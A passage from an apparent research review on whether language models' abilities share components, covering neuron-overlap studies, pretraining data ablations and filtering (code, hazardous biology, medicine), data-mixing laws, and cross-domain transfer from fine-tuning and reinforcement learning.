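*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compares the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks come from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. A clustering program given only the overlaps largely recovered the four domains.

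They then took the neurons important for one task and replaced their activity while the model did a different task. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain the neurons came from | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
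| All | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Han and colleagues found that interfering with a network's neurons for one domain has little effect on the others. Jensen cited this kind of selective damage in people as evidence against Thomson's theory.

However, their experiment could easily have missed the kind of bottleneck that process overlap theory treats as central to the general factor. A neuron gets a high score only if its activity differs between the two versions of a question. A part that helps the network read the instructions or follow the answer format does the same job for both versions, so it scores close to zero. Han and colleagues also looked only at feed-forward neurons, at the last token before the answer, which leaves out attention heads like the ones in GPT-2's two tasks. The 3.0% overlap they did find is small, but neurons chosen at random would overlap by only about 0.05%.

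A narrower comparison had a similar result. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found that five models used similar circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a different one for spelling out the same sum without solving it. The circuit therefore depended more on the task than on whether the sum was written in digits or words. They also compared two tasks that ought to favour sharing, because both involve working out which items belong together. One was to say which part of a sum to calculate first, and the other was to find the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence. Neither task's circuit could do the other task. Word problems were less informative, because the models got only 11% to 37% of them right.

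Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may not break a sum into steps as people do. They cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a narrow rule, such as favouring certain answers when a number falls within a particular range, and many rough rules together can single out the right answer. If so, a network may have no general procedure for addition that other tasks could use. Different tasks can still share the rules, as the common core for symbols, code and word problems suggests.

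Circuits for the same task also vary from model to model. GPT-2 Small has heads that make the correct name less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes, while the corresponding head in GPT-2 Medium helps by making the wrong name less likely. The pattern of overlap between tasks is more stable. Han and colleagues compared this pattern across models and found an average rank agreement (Kendall's τ) of 0.70. Kisako and colleagues found weaker agreement in how their ten tasks grouped.

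### Reasoning about minds and about meaning

Working out what people believe and what they mean seem to be closely related skills. If a friend says "lovely weather" in a storm, you need some idea of what the friend thinks to recognize the irony. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models use the same internal machinery for both. Across 48 models, average scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68.

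That correlation alone is not evidence of a special link, because Ilić and Gignac's much more varied tests correlated slightly more strongly on average. Tsvilodub and colleagues also showed that scores on reasoning about minds predicted scores on implied meaning better than two general language benchmarks did. This is better evidence of a link, though a third ability could explain both sets of scores.

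They therefore looked inside 20 of the models. They compared activity on stories about, for example, a person with a false belief with activity on stories about an outdated bus timetable, which contains false information but involves no beliefs. They then set to zero the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, at most 1% of the total. Accuracy fell on both kinds of social task, somewhat more than when they zeroed the same number of units that barely distinguished the stories.

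Only the prediction about specificity failed. Accuracy on the general language benchmarks did not clearly fall, but the researchers could not show that zeroing the units damaged implied meaning more than general language. It also made the models worse at tracking which object is in which box, at least for some ways of selecting the units. The shared machinery may therefore track who and what is where in a story, which many tasks need, and not be for understanding minds in particular. Hanna and colleagues' warning about zeroing also applies. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

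### From shared parts to correlated scores

If two tasks use the same parts of a model, this can explain why their scores correlate only if models differ in how well those parts work. If induction heads work equally well in every model on a leaderboard, they contribute nothing to the general factor, no matter how many tasks depend on them.

A rough calculation suggests that direct sharing of neurons might contribute little to the correlations between scores. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 23% of their neurons, and 3.0% means about 6%. If neurons acted as Thomson's independent bonds, scores would correlate at 0.23 within a domain and 0.06 between domains. Epoch AI's median correlations were much higher, at 0.79 within a category of benchmarks and 0.68 between categories.

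Suppose instead that each test uses 50 skills, that two tests share 23% of them within a domain and 6% between domains, as with neurons, and that any two skills correlate at 0.04 across models. The earlier formula for joint acquisition then gives correlations of 0.75 within a domain and 0.69 between domains. This reproduces both the high correlations and the small gap, and nearly all of the correlation comes from skills that models acquire together. The close match is partly luck, because neurons are not the same as skills and Epoch AI's categories differ from Han and colleagues' domains. Even so, related tasks share about four times as many neurons as unrelated tasks do, while their scores correlate only slightly more.

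Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, looked for signs of general capability in a network's overall organisation instead. They estimated which output words each column of a model's parameter tables makes more or less likely, sorted the columns of each table into 32 groups with similar effects, and measured how much the raw parameters within a group differed. Across 48 models, those that ranked higher on benchmarks tended to have more variety within these groups, with a rank correlation of 0.904. But the measure doesn't compare tasks, so it can't show whether law and algebra use the same parameters. Anything else that changes steadily as models get larger or better trained could also track the rankings.

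A decisive study would test, across many pairs of tasks, whether the overlap between their circuits predicts how strongly their scores correlate across models. If shared components cause the general factor, pairs with more overlap should correlate more strongly, even after controlling for subject matter, difficulty and model size. If joint acquisition causes it, overlap should make little difference. Han and colleagues' 46 tasks give 1,035 pairs with known overlaps, but their study covers only six models, far too few to measure correlations between scores, and all six had to be good at the tasks. A decisive study would need scores on the same tasks from dozens of models, including weak ones.

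de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, come close, though with a single skill. They gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. A circuit for a task that a model usually fails is hard to define, so they looked for the parts behind whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong.

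Among 13 models, those whose circuit for sums written in English words overlapped more with their circuit for sums in digits tended to solve the English sums more accurately, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant. With so few models, these estimates are imprecise (the 95% range for English is roughly 0.34 to 0.92), so the languages may not really differ. On individual sums in words, models were almost always wrong when they hardly used their digit circuit, and more likely to be right when they did use it, though they still often failed.

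This is good evidence that reusing a circuit helps a model carry a skill from one format to another. Models also differed in how much they reused a circuit, and their scores differed accordingly. Both would have to be true if shared components produced the general factor. But sums in digits and sums in words involve the same skill. The study didn't test whether overlap between circuits for different skills, such as algebra and law, predicts which skills' scores rise together.

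## Does changing the pretraining data change one ability or many?

Researchers can test whether a model could learn one task without another by changing its training text, since the parts a trained network uses for the two tasks don't show this. In a data ablation, they train otherwise matched models with and without one kind of text, then compare them on many tests. If removing the text behind one ability weakens others, the abilities probably share components. If the others stay the same, that is weaker evidence that the abilities are separate, because the model may still learn a shared procedure from other text.

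### Taking text out means putting other text in

Suppose 20% of a model's pretraining data is code. If a developer removes the code but keeps the total number of tokens the same, as is usual, the model trains on 25% more of everything else. It might then do better on history questions because the code had hurt its performance, or because it trained on more history text.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, dealt with this by running the experiment in two ways. In the competitive setting, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, and more code meant less ordinary language. In the additive setting, every model saw 132 billion tokens of ordinary language, with code added on top. If code makes up a share m of the mixture, the total is then

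N_total = N_language / (1 − m),

which comes to 264 billion tokens when half the mixture is code. The additive setting keeps the amount of language constant, but a model with more code also gets more training.

No design avoids the problem entirely, because changing the amount of code also changes either the amount of language or the total. But two comparisons together are informative. If a model trained on language and code does worse than a model trained on the same language alone, adding the code did harm. If it does better than a model trained on the same total amount of data, all of it language, code was more useful than extra language.

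### Code in the training text

Developers include code in the pretraining data even for models not meant mainly for programming, partly because many believe it improves reasoning. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) reports that code made up 4.5% of the pretraining text for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. To test the belief about reasoning, the study used models of 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

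In one experiment, researchers trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with between 0% and 100% code. Reasoning in ordinary language was best at 25% code, scoring 3.4% higher than with no code (a relative change, like the others in this study). Reasoning scores held up until code reached 75% of the mixture, but with nothing except code they were 18.3% lower. Factual knowledge got steadily worse, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. Because each model saw the same number of tokens, adding code meant removing text, and the factual losses may simply reflect that missing text. Only one model was trained on each mixture, so the small gain in reasoning could be partly luck.

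A different experiment gives better evidence that code helps with reasoning. One model was trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% ordinary text. It scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone, though it was trained on less than half as much text.

The timing and quality of the code also mattered. Developers often finish pretraining with a short phase on better data. When Aryabumi and colleagues made 20% of that data code, factual scores rose by 10.1%, compared with 3.1% when the final phase had no code. So code doesn't always reduce factual knowledge, even when it replaces other text. In models trained only on code, replacing a tenth of that code with checked, computer-written Python problems raised reasoning scores by 9%.

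Petty and colleagues used models with 374 million parameters and trained five for each mixture, so their results depend less on chance. Code helped with translating sentences into a formal notation, especially when familiar phrases appeared in unfamiliar positions. On the harder sentences in one of these tests, the fitted trend implied a gain of about 15 percentage points between no code and all code. The models hardly improved at closing brackets, so that alone doesn't explain the gain. Code also helped with arithmetic, though in the competitive setting the benefit peaked at 40% to 50% code.

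Other abilities got worse, including turning active sentences into passive ones, understanding implied answers and recalling simple facts, such as how many legs a horse has. These scores fell even in the additive setting, where every model saw the same amount of ordinary language, so the code itself must have lowered them.

Across a large collection of multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, code had no clear effect on the average score, but it increased the differences between tasks. The gains in the most improved quarter of tasks were larger than chance would explain. If code strengthened one ability behind every test, the scores should have risen together.

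*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that pretraining on different types of text generated by simple algorithms improved different reasoning skills. Code contains many patterns like those in the generated text, so its benefits may be separate gains in several skills rather than one improvement in reasoning.

### Facts need room and procedures need practice

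The code studies also kept model size fixed, which may matter more for some skills than for others. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested this with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. The computation that training takes is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens.

Their smallest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, is enough to train 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or 200 million parameters on 5 billion. For each of nine budgets, they looked for the split between parameters and tokens that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to factual questions, and the split that gave the lowest loss on code.

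With the same compute, larger models trained on less text did best on factual questions, while smaller models trained on more text did best on code. The training mixture had about three times as much factual text as code, which could have caused this difference. A further experiment at the smallest compute budget therefore varied the share of code from 11% to over 80%, and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. Increasing the share of either type improved the matching skill and raised the best model size for it. But even at equal shares, the best model size was larger for factual questions than for code.

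Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than procedures. A network can store one procedure for multiplication and use it on any pair of numbers, but storing the capital of France doesn't help it store the capital of Peru.

This may change how we should read the earlier code studies. Petty and colleagues trained their models on about 350 tokens per parameter, and Aryabumi and colleagues used over 400 in their experiment with six mixtures. A common rule for making the best use of computation is about 20 tokens per parameter. Models this small relative to their training data probably had little room left for facts, so code may have harmed factual recall by taking up space that a larger model would have had to spare. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

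It also gives one reason why the general factor can't explain everything. Two developers could use the same data mixture and the same amount of computation, with one training a large model on less text and the other training a small model on more. The large model would tend to do better on factual questions and the small one on code.

Another way to compare facts and procedures is to ask which documents a model relies on for each. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two models made by the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Retraining a model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect with a formula:

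influence of document x on answer f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the list of the model's parameters, and L is its loss on the document. The last term shows how the parameters would need to change to alter that loss. The first term shows how the answer's loss responds to changes in the parameters. H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. It converts a small change in the document's weight into a change in the parameters.

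For each of two models, Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 simple mathematics questions. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one.

The mathematics questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations. Documents that influenced the model's answer to one question usually had a similar influence on its answers to others of the same type. The answers almost never appeared in the 500 most influential documents, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. Many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or in code. Each one also had less influence than the top documents did for factual questions.

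So the models seem to learn facts separately but build up a procedure from many examples. However, the method only estimates the effect of leaving a document out of pretraining, without removing it. In a smaller check on later training, removing the documents it ranked highly reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. The similarity was also between questions that used the same type of calculation, such as finding a slope, so it doesn't explain why models that are good at slopes are also good at law.

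### Filtering out a subject

If models store facts separately, developers should be able to remove a specialist subject without much damage elsewhere. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on the subject.

The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The filtered models were then trained on some of the remaining text more than once to keep the total amount of training text the same, so this was a competitive design.

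On the standard test of hazardous biology, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. To measure the loss of knowledge more accurately, the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version, in which they never presented the options together and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

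| Test | Unfiltered | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 42.97 | 35.37 |
| Hazardous biology, options judged separately | 36.34 | 24.44 |
| MMLU (many school and professional subjects) | 44.92 | 43.21 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.44 | 75.73 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 47.08 | 47.29 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 55.75 | 55.90 |
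| Average of the four general tests | 56.05 | 55.53 |

The filtered model did no better than guessing when it judged the options separately. But on multiple choice it kept more than half of its advantage over guessing, perhaps because some questions still contained clues to the answer.

General ability fell by about half a point, too little to mean much. The other three filtered models, which used different combinations of filters, averaged between 56.2 and 57.9 on the general tests, slightly above the unfiltered model. Removing text about hazardous biology is unlikely to improve everyday reasoning, so these differences probably come from chance or from the replacement text.

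The filtered models had lost the facts, but they could still find answers in a technical passage. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary.

The models were also slow to relearn the subject during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This suggests that they mostly lost separate knowledge, since models that still had the shared machinery should otherwise have relearned the subject quickly.

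Filtering seems to work less well on general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier studies in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, but a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from many kinds of text because the tendency doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

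### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents discards useful text and misses unwanted passages in documents on other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual medical tokens. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. They wanted to keep knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

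Only about 23% of their documents had no medical tokens. A filter for whole documents flagged 18% of all the documents, but only half of the tokens in the flagged ones were medical. A model can also learn a lot from scattered phrases. GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that happened to quote it.

The token filter had two versions. In one, the model could read medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced each medical token, so the model never saw those tokens.

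The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model trained with blank markers, it was about 1/7,000 of the computation that model had used. When whole documents were filtered out instead, it was about 1/30. Computation in this study grew roughly with the square of model size, because larger models also got proportionally more text. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million.

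The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. After chatbot training, models with the token filter answered everyday health questions correctly less often, with the paper reporting a tenfold reduction in one place and up to twentyfold in another. One of these models suggested that bullying and social media could cause botulism.

Outside medicine, biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not noticeably change. We would expect this if medicine shares some knowledge with biology and very little with law. But part of the drop in biology may have come from the filter removing biology text by mistake, since the boundary between the two subjects is unclear. For example, Rathi and Radford counted human physiology and virology as medicine, but not most biochemistry.

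The gap in medicine widened as the models grew. Larger filtered models predicted other text better, but this compensated less and less for the missing medical text. If general ability could largely replace specialist training, the gap should have narrowed. The trend may not continue, because a very capable model might infer more from the few medical passages a filter misses.

Filtering also had to be thorough and start early. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. The quantization model predicts that filtering must be thorough, because a language model needs only a limited number of examples to learn each unit.

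### Measuring how one subject affects another

An ablation compares a few data mixtures, while data-mixing laws use many to estimate how the share of each kind of text affects the loss on every other kind. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that training large models on every possible mixture would cost too much, so developers train small models on a range of mixtures and fit a formula to the results.

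*Aioli* (2024) tested the formula

L_i = c_i + b_i exp(−Σ_j A_ij p_j),

where L_i is the loss on text of type i and p_j is the share of type j in the mixture. The number A_ij describes how much text of type j helps with type i, and c_i and b_i are constants. Across six sets of data, the formula explained 99.1% of the variation in loss on average. A different formula in *BiMix* (2024) predicted the loss on each type of text to within 1%.

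Here is an invented example. Suppose that the loss on mathematics text is

L = 1.5 + 2 exp(−(1 × web + 3 × mathematics + 2 × code)).

With 80% web text, 10% mathematics and 10% code, the sum in the inner brackets is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3, which gives a loss of 2.05. The next table shows what happens when a tenth of the mixture changes from one type of text to another.

| Change to the mixture | Sum in the inner brackets | Loss on mathematics |
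|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.3 | 2.05 |
| Web text replaced with mathematics | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| Web text replaced with code | 1.4 | 1.99 |
| Mathematics replaced with code | 1.2 | 2.10 |

Replacing web text with code improves mathematics ability about half as much as replacing it with mathematics text would, but the same amount of code does harm when it replaces mathematics text. The effect of code therefore depends on what it replaces, as in the competitive ablations.

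Only the differences between the numbers in front of the shares are meaningful, so the 2 in front of code doesn't show that code helps with mathematics in absolute terms. The shares always add up to 1, so subtracting 2 from all three numbers lowers the sum by 2 for every mixture. Changing the constant in front of the exponential from 2 to 0.27 cancels this out. The new formula has −1 for web text, 1 for mathematics and 0 for code, which makes web text seem harmful and code useless, but its predictions are the same as before.

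To measure absolute effects, researchers also have to vary the total amount of text. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts loss from the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the mixture. Such a law could in principle separate the benefit of adding code from the harm of having less of something else.

If subjects were independent, a model's loss on each would depend only on how much text it had seen on that subject. *RegMix* (2024) found something close to this for one collection of mathematics problems, whose loss followed a nearly straight line when plotted against its share of the training data on logarithmic scales. For most other types of text, including general web pages, the share of that type alone was not enough to predict the loss on it.

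Those cross-effects show that the types of text are not independent, but that may only be because their content overlaps. Web pages include medical advice, programming tutorials and recipes, so training on them is partly training on other subjects. *BiMix* reports less interference between types in a carefully deduplicated collection, which suggests that some of the apparent transfer comes from the same text appearing under several labels. Training on code might also lower the loss on mathematics text by making its symbols easier to predict, without making the model better at mathematics.

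### Which explanations fit the results

The filtering results are strong evidence against the simplest form of Thomson's theory, in which every test draws at random on most of one pool of skills. In that case, a change in one test score should carry over to another in proportion to their correlation. The hazardous biology score fell by 11.9 points when the model judged each option separately. If test scores vary by similar amounts across models and correlate at 0.73, the other scores should have fallen by nearly 9 points, but they fell by about half a point on average. The results are compatible with a version of Thomson's theory in which tests share a common core and also use skills of their own, because the filter could have removed only the biology test's own skills.

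The view that knowledge comes in separate units and the view that developers build each ability separately both explain the filtering results more naturally than the compression view does. But the compression view makes almost the same prediction, since a network should keep its shared procedures as long as other subjects need them. This fits well with the finding that O'Brien and colleagues' models can answer biology questions from a supplied passage. Filtering out a specialist subject therefore can't show whether the remaining abilities share procedures.

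The code experiments are better evidence of shared components. A model that has seen less than half as much ordinary text but reasons better in ordinary language must have learned something useful from code, which wouldn't happen if abilities were completely independent. But the benefits were uneven and some abilities got worse, so the results fit a smaller set of shared procedures, or units of knowledge that build on one another, rather than a single ability that rises with any good training.

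None of these studies removed a basic skill from every subject, although the theories disagree most about what that would do. A researcher could try to delete every passage of multi-step reasoning, whether about physics, law or cooking, then train a model on the rest and test it on all three subjects. If skills combine as Arora and Goyal propose, or if subjects share procedures, performance should fall in all three. The results of Ruis and colleagues suggest that deleting these passages would be difficult, because models learn procedures from many documents that each contribute a little.

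The filtering studies show that some of the correlation between subjects depends on developers making similar choices. Suppose that medical and legal scores correlate at 0.8 across models, with a standard deviation of 10 points each. If a random half of the developers filtered medical text out of their training data and their models lost 20 points on the medical test, the variance of the medical scores would double, but their covariance with the legal scores would stay the same. The correlation would fall to 0.57, even though the connection between medicine and law within each network had not changed.

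## Does later training on one domain spread to others?

Researchers can also study transfer by training a finished model further on one subject and comparing it with the original. If subjects share component skills, scores on the other subjects should rise too.

### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate answers. Researchers show it a problem with a full solution, often written by a stronger model, and adjust the parameters to make each token of that solution more likely.

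In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and researchers reward the correct ones. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times. An attempt earns a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes that attempt more or less likely in proportion to

(r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each correct one counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the problem because there is no correct attempt to reinforce. This kind of training can therefore only build on solutions the model already finds sometimes.

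### Three explanations for a higher score

Measured transfer depends on the starting model. A freshly pretrained network may be able to answer a multiple-choice question but produce rambling text, or fail to put the letter where the scoring program looks for it. Almost any later training fixes this, so scores rise in every subject. An instruction-tuned model has less to gain. Researchers also need to test unrelated tasks, such as conversation, because a study that trains a model on algebra and tests it only on physics would miss losses elsewhere.

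When training on one subject raises a model's score in another, the model may have learned a new ability that both subjects require. Training may instead have brought out an ability the model already had, or only improved the format of its answers.

To tell a new ability from an old one, researchers can give the original model many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability

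1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and is almost certain to solve it within 1,024. If the original model can solve as many problems this way as the trained one, training probably brought out an ability the model already had.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 existing open reasoning models. Models trained with reinforcement learning mostly kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often got worse at tasks like following instructions. But most of the supervised models had started from instruction-tuned models, and the reinforcement learning models from models with only pretraining, which had more to gain from learning how to format answers.

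Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model, and another learned only from rewards for correct answers. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
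|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

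The two methods improved mathematics scores by about the same amount but had very different effects on other domains. Programming scores rose by 11 points with reinforcement learning and fell by 8 with supervised training.

Some of the other changes look like effects of format. ACPBench is multiple choice, and the original model scored 10.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its score rose to between 65% and 69% in every training run, so the models probably just learned to give answers in the right format. The supervised model's 2.3% on HaluEval is also far below what guessing would give on a test of telling true from false. The model may still have had the ability but obscured its answers with unnecessary reasoning. When asked to write a resignation email, for instance, it became more likely to use words like "Hmm" and "Wait".

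These format effects distort the study's summary measure, the transferability index:

100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests).

The reinforcement-trained model had an index of about 80 on the other reasoning tests, but nearly 90% of its total relative gain on them came from ACPBench. Without that test, the index would be about 15. Another supervised model, trained to imitate shorter solutions, had an index of 741.5, mainly because it made the same jump on ACPBench but hardly improved at mathematics.

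Even without ACPBench, reinforcement learning raised the average score on the other three reasoning tests from 36.6% to 46.2%, while the supervised model in the table averaged 37.5%. Something useful carried over, though the scores don't show whether it was new.

The methods probably differ because reinforcement learning reinforces the model's own solutions, which changes the model less. Huan and colleagues measured how far training had shifted the models' next-token predictions. On instruction-following prompts, the predictions of the model that imitated shorter solutions had shifted about 15 times as far as those of the reinforcement-trained model.

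### Which domains benefit from others

Researchers have also tested training on domains other than mathematics. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (such as predicting a program's output) and tables. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each copy on 3,000 problems from a single domain.

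Scores in mathematics, code and science rose readily when the models trained on other domains. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose mainly when the models trained on data from the same domain. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores more on the easier tests than on the harder ones.

The final Guru models, trained on all six domains, scored 39% and 45% on Zebra Puzzle, where the solver combines clues to work out who lives where. Four models of the same two sizes that other developers had trained on mathematics scored about 1% or less, although they got 81% to 90% on MATH500. The puzzle gives partial credit, so scores that close to zero may partly reflect answers in the wrong format.

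Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining covers mathematics, code and science so well that almost any further training brings those abilities out, while the other domains require new learning. They did not measure how much of each subject the models had seen, but tests that allowed repeated attempts give their explanation some support. On AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model matched its Guru version at 64 attempts. On Zebra Puzzle, both Guru models solved problems that their original models did not.

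In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern after training Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
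| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved the model's mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. The logic problems are unlikely to have taught the model much algebra, so training probably brought out mathematics it already knew or improved its answer format. The science gains are even weaker evidence that learning spread between domains. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the model scored about 10% before training and only 20% after training on mathematics, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

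These figures also allow a rough test of the bonds model's prediction that the ratio of the gain on an untrained test to the gain on the trained one, in standard deviations, equals their correlation. The standard deviations cancel if you multiply the ratios for the two directions. For mathematics and logic, this gives

r² = (9.0 / 25.7) × (24.2 / 76.6) = 0.11,

so r = 0.33. The six pairs of domains average 0.28, and range from 0.15 to 0.52. This is far below the correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found across models, even though improvements in format count as transfer here. The formula assumes that training improves all of a test's bonds equally, which is unrealistic, but the gap is large enough to suggest that shared skills explain only part of the general factor.

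Training on one domain can also reduce performance in another. In the same study, a model trained on science scored 38% on the science test, but only 25% after further training on mathematics. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 41%.

### Does the pattern hold in other models?

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but many other scores rose in one model and fell in the other. The Gemma model was already instruction-tuned, so it had less to gain from learning the format, which may explain some of the difference.

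Results from smaller models vary too. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that training Qwen3-1.7B on tables raised its simulation score by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. In the Guru study, training on tables had not produced a large gain in simulation. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports small losses outside mathematics throughout a training run on mathematics, and the losses grew as training continued.

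The 2026 replications used models with at most 14 billion parameters, smaller than the larger Guru model and probably far smaller than the leading commercial models. Stronger models may have more abilities for training to bring out, so these results may not apply to them.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives the best evidence that mathematics training brings out existing ability. Reinforcement learning on chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics problems did. Rewarding only correct answers, however, did much less for open-ended writing.

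Results from repeated attempts support the same conclusion for mathematics, though not for every task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that the trained models usually did better than the originals on one attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. For example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and after training it always solves 60% of the problems and never the rest. Its single-attempt score rises from 10% to 60%, but the original model would solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts. On BoxNet, however, a planning task that Qwen rarely solved before training, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

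They also compared the strategies in the model's written solutions. Training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies may not have been new, since a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

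They argue that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model tends to use. Mathematics training improves performance on another task when it reinforces a strategy that task also needs, and harms performance when it displaces that strategy. This explains how training can help or hurt other tasks without the model learning any new skill.

### Teaching a model to combine skills

Researchers need to know what a model could do beforehand to find out whether reinforcement learning taught it something new. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore invented 25 functions that change strings of text, for example by removing repeated letters. They gave the functions meaningless names and taught each one separately to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

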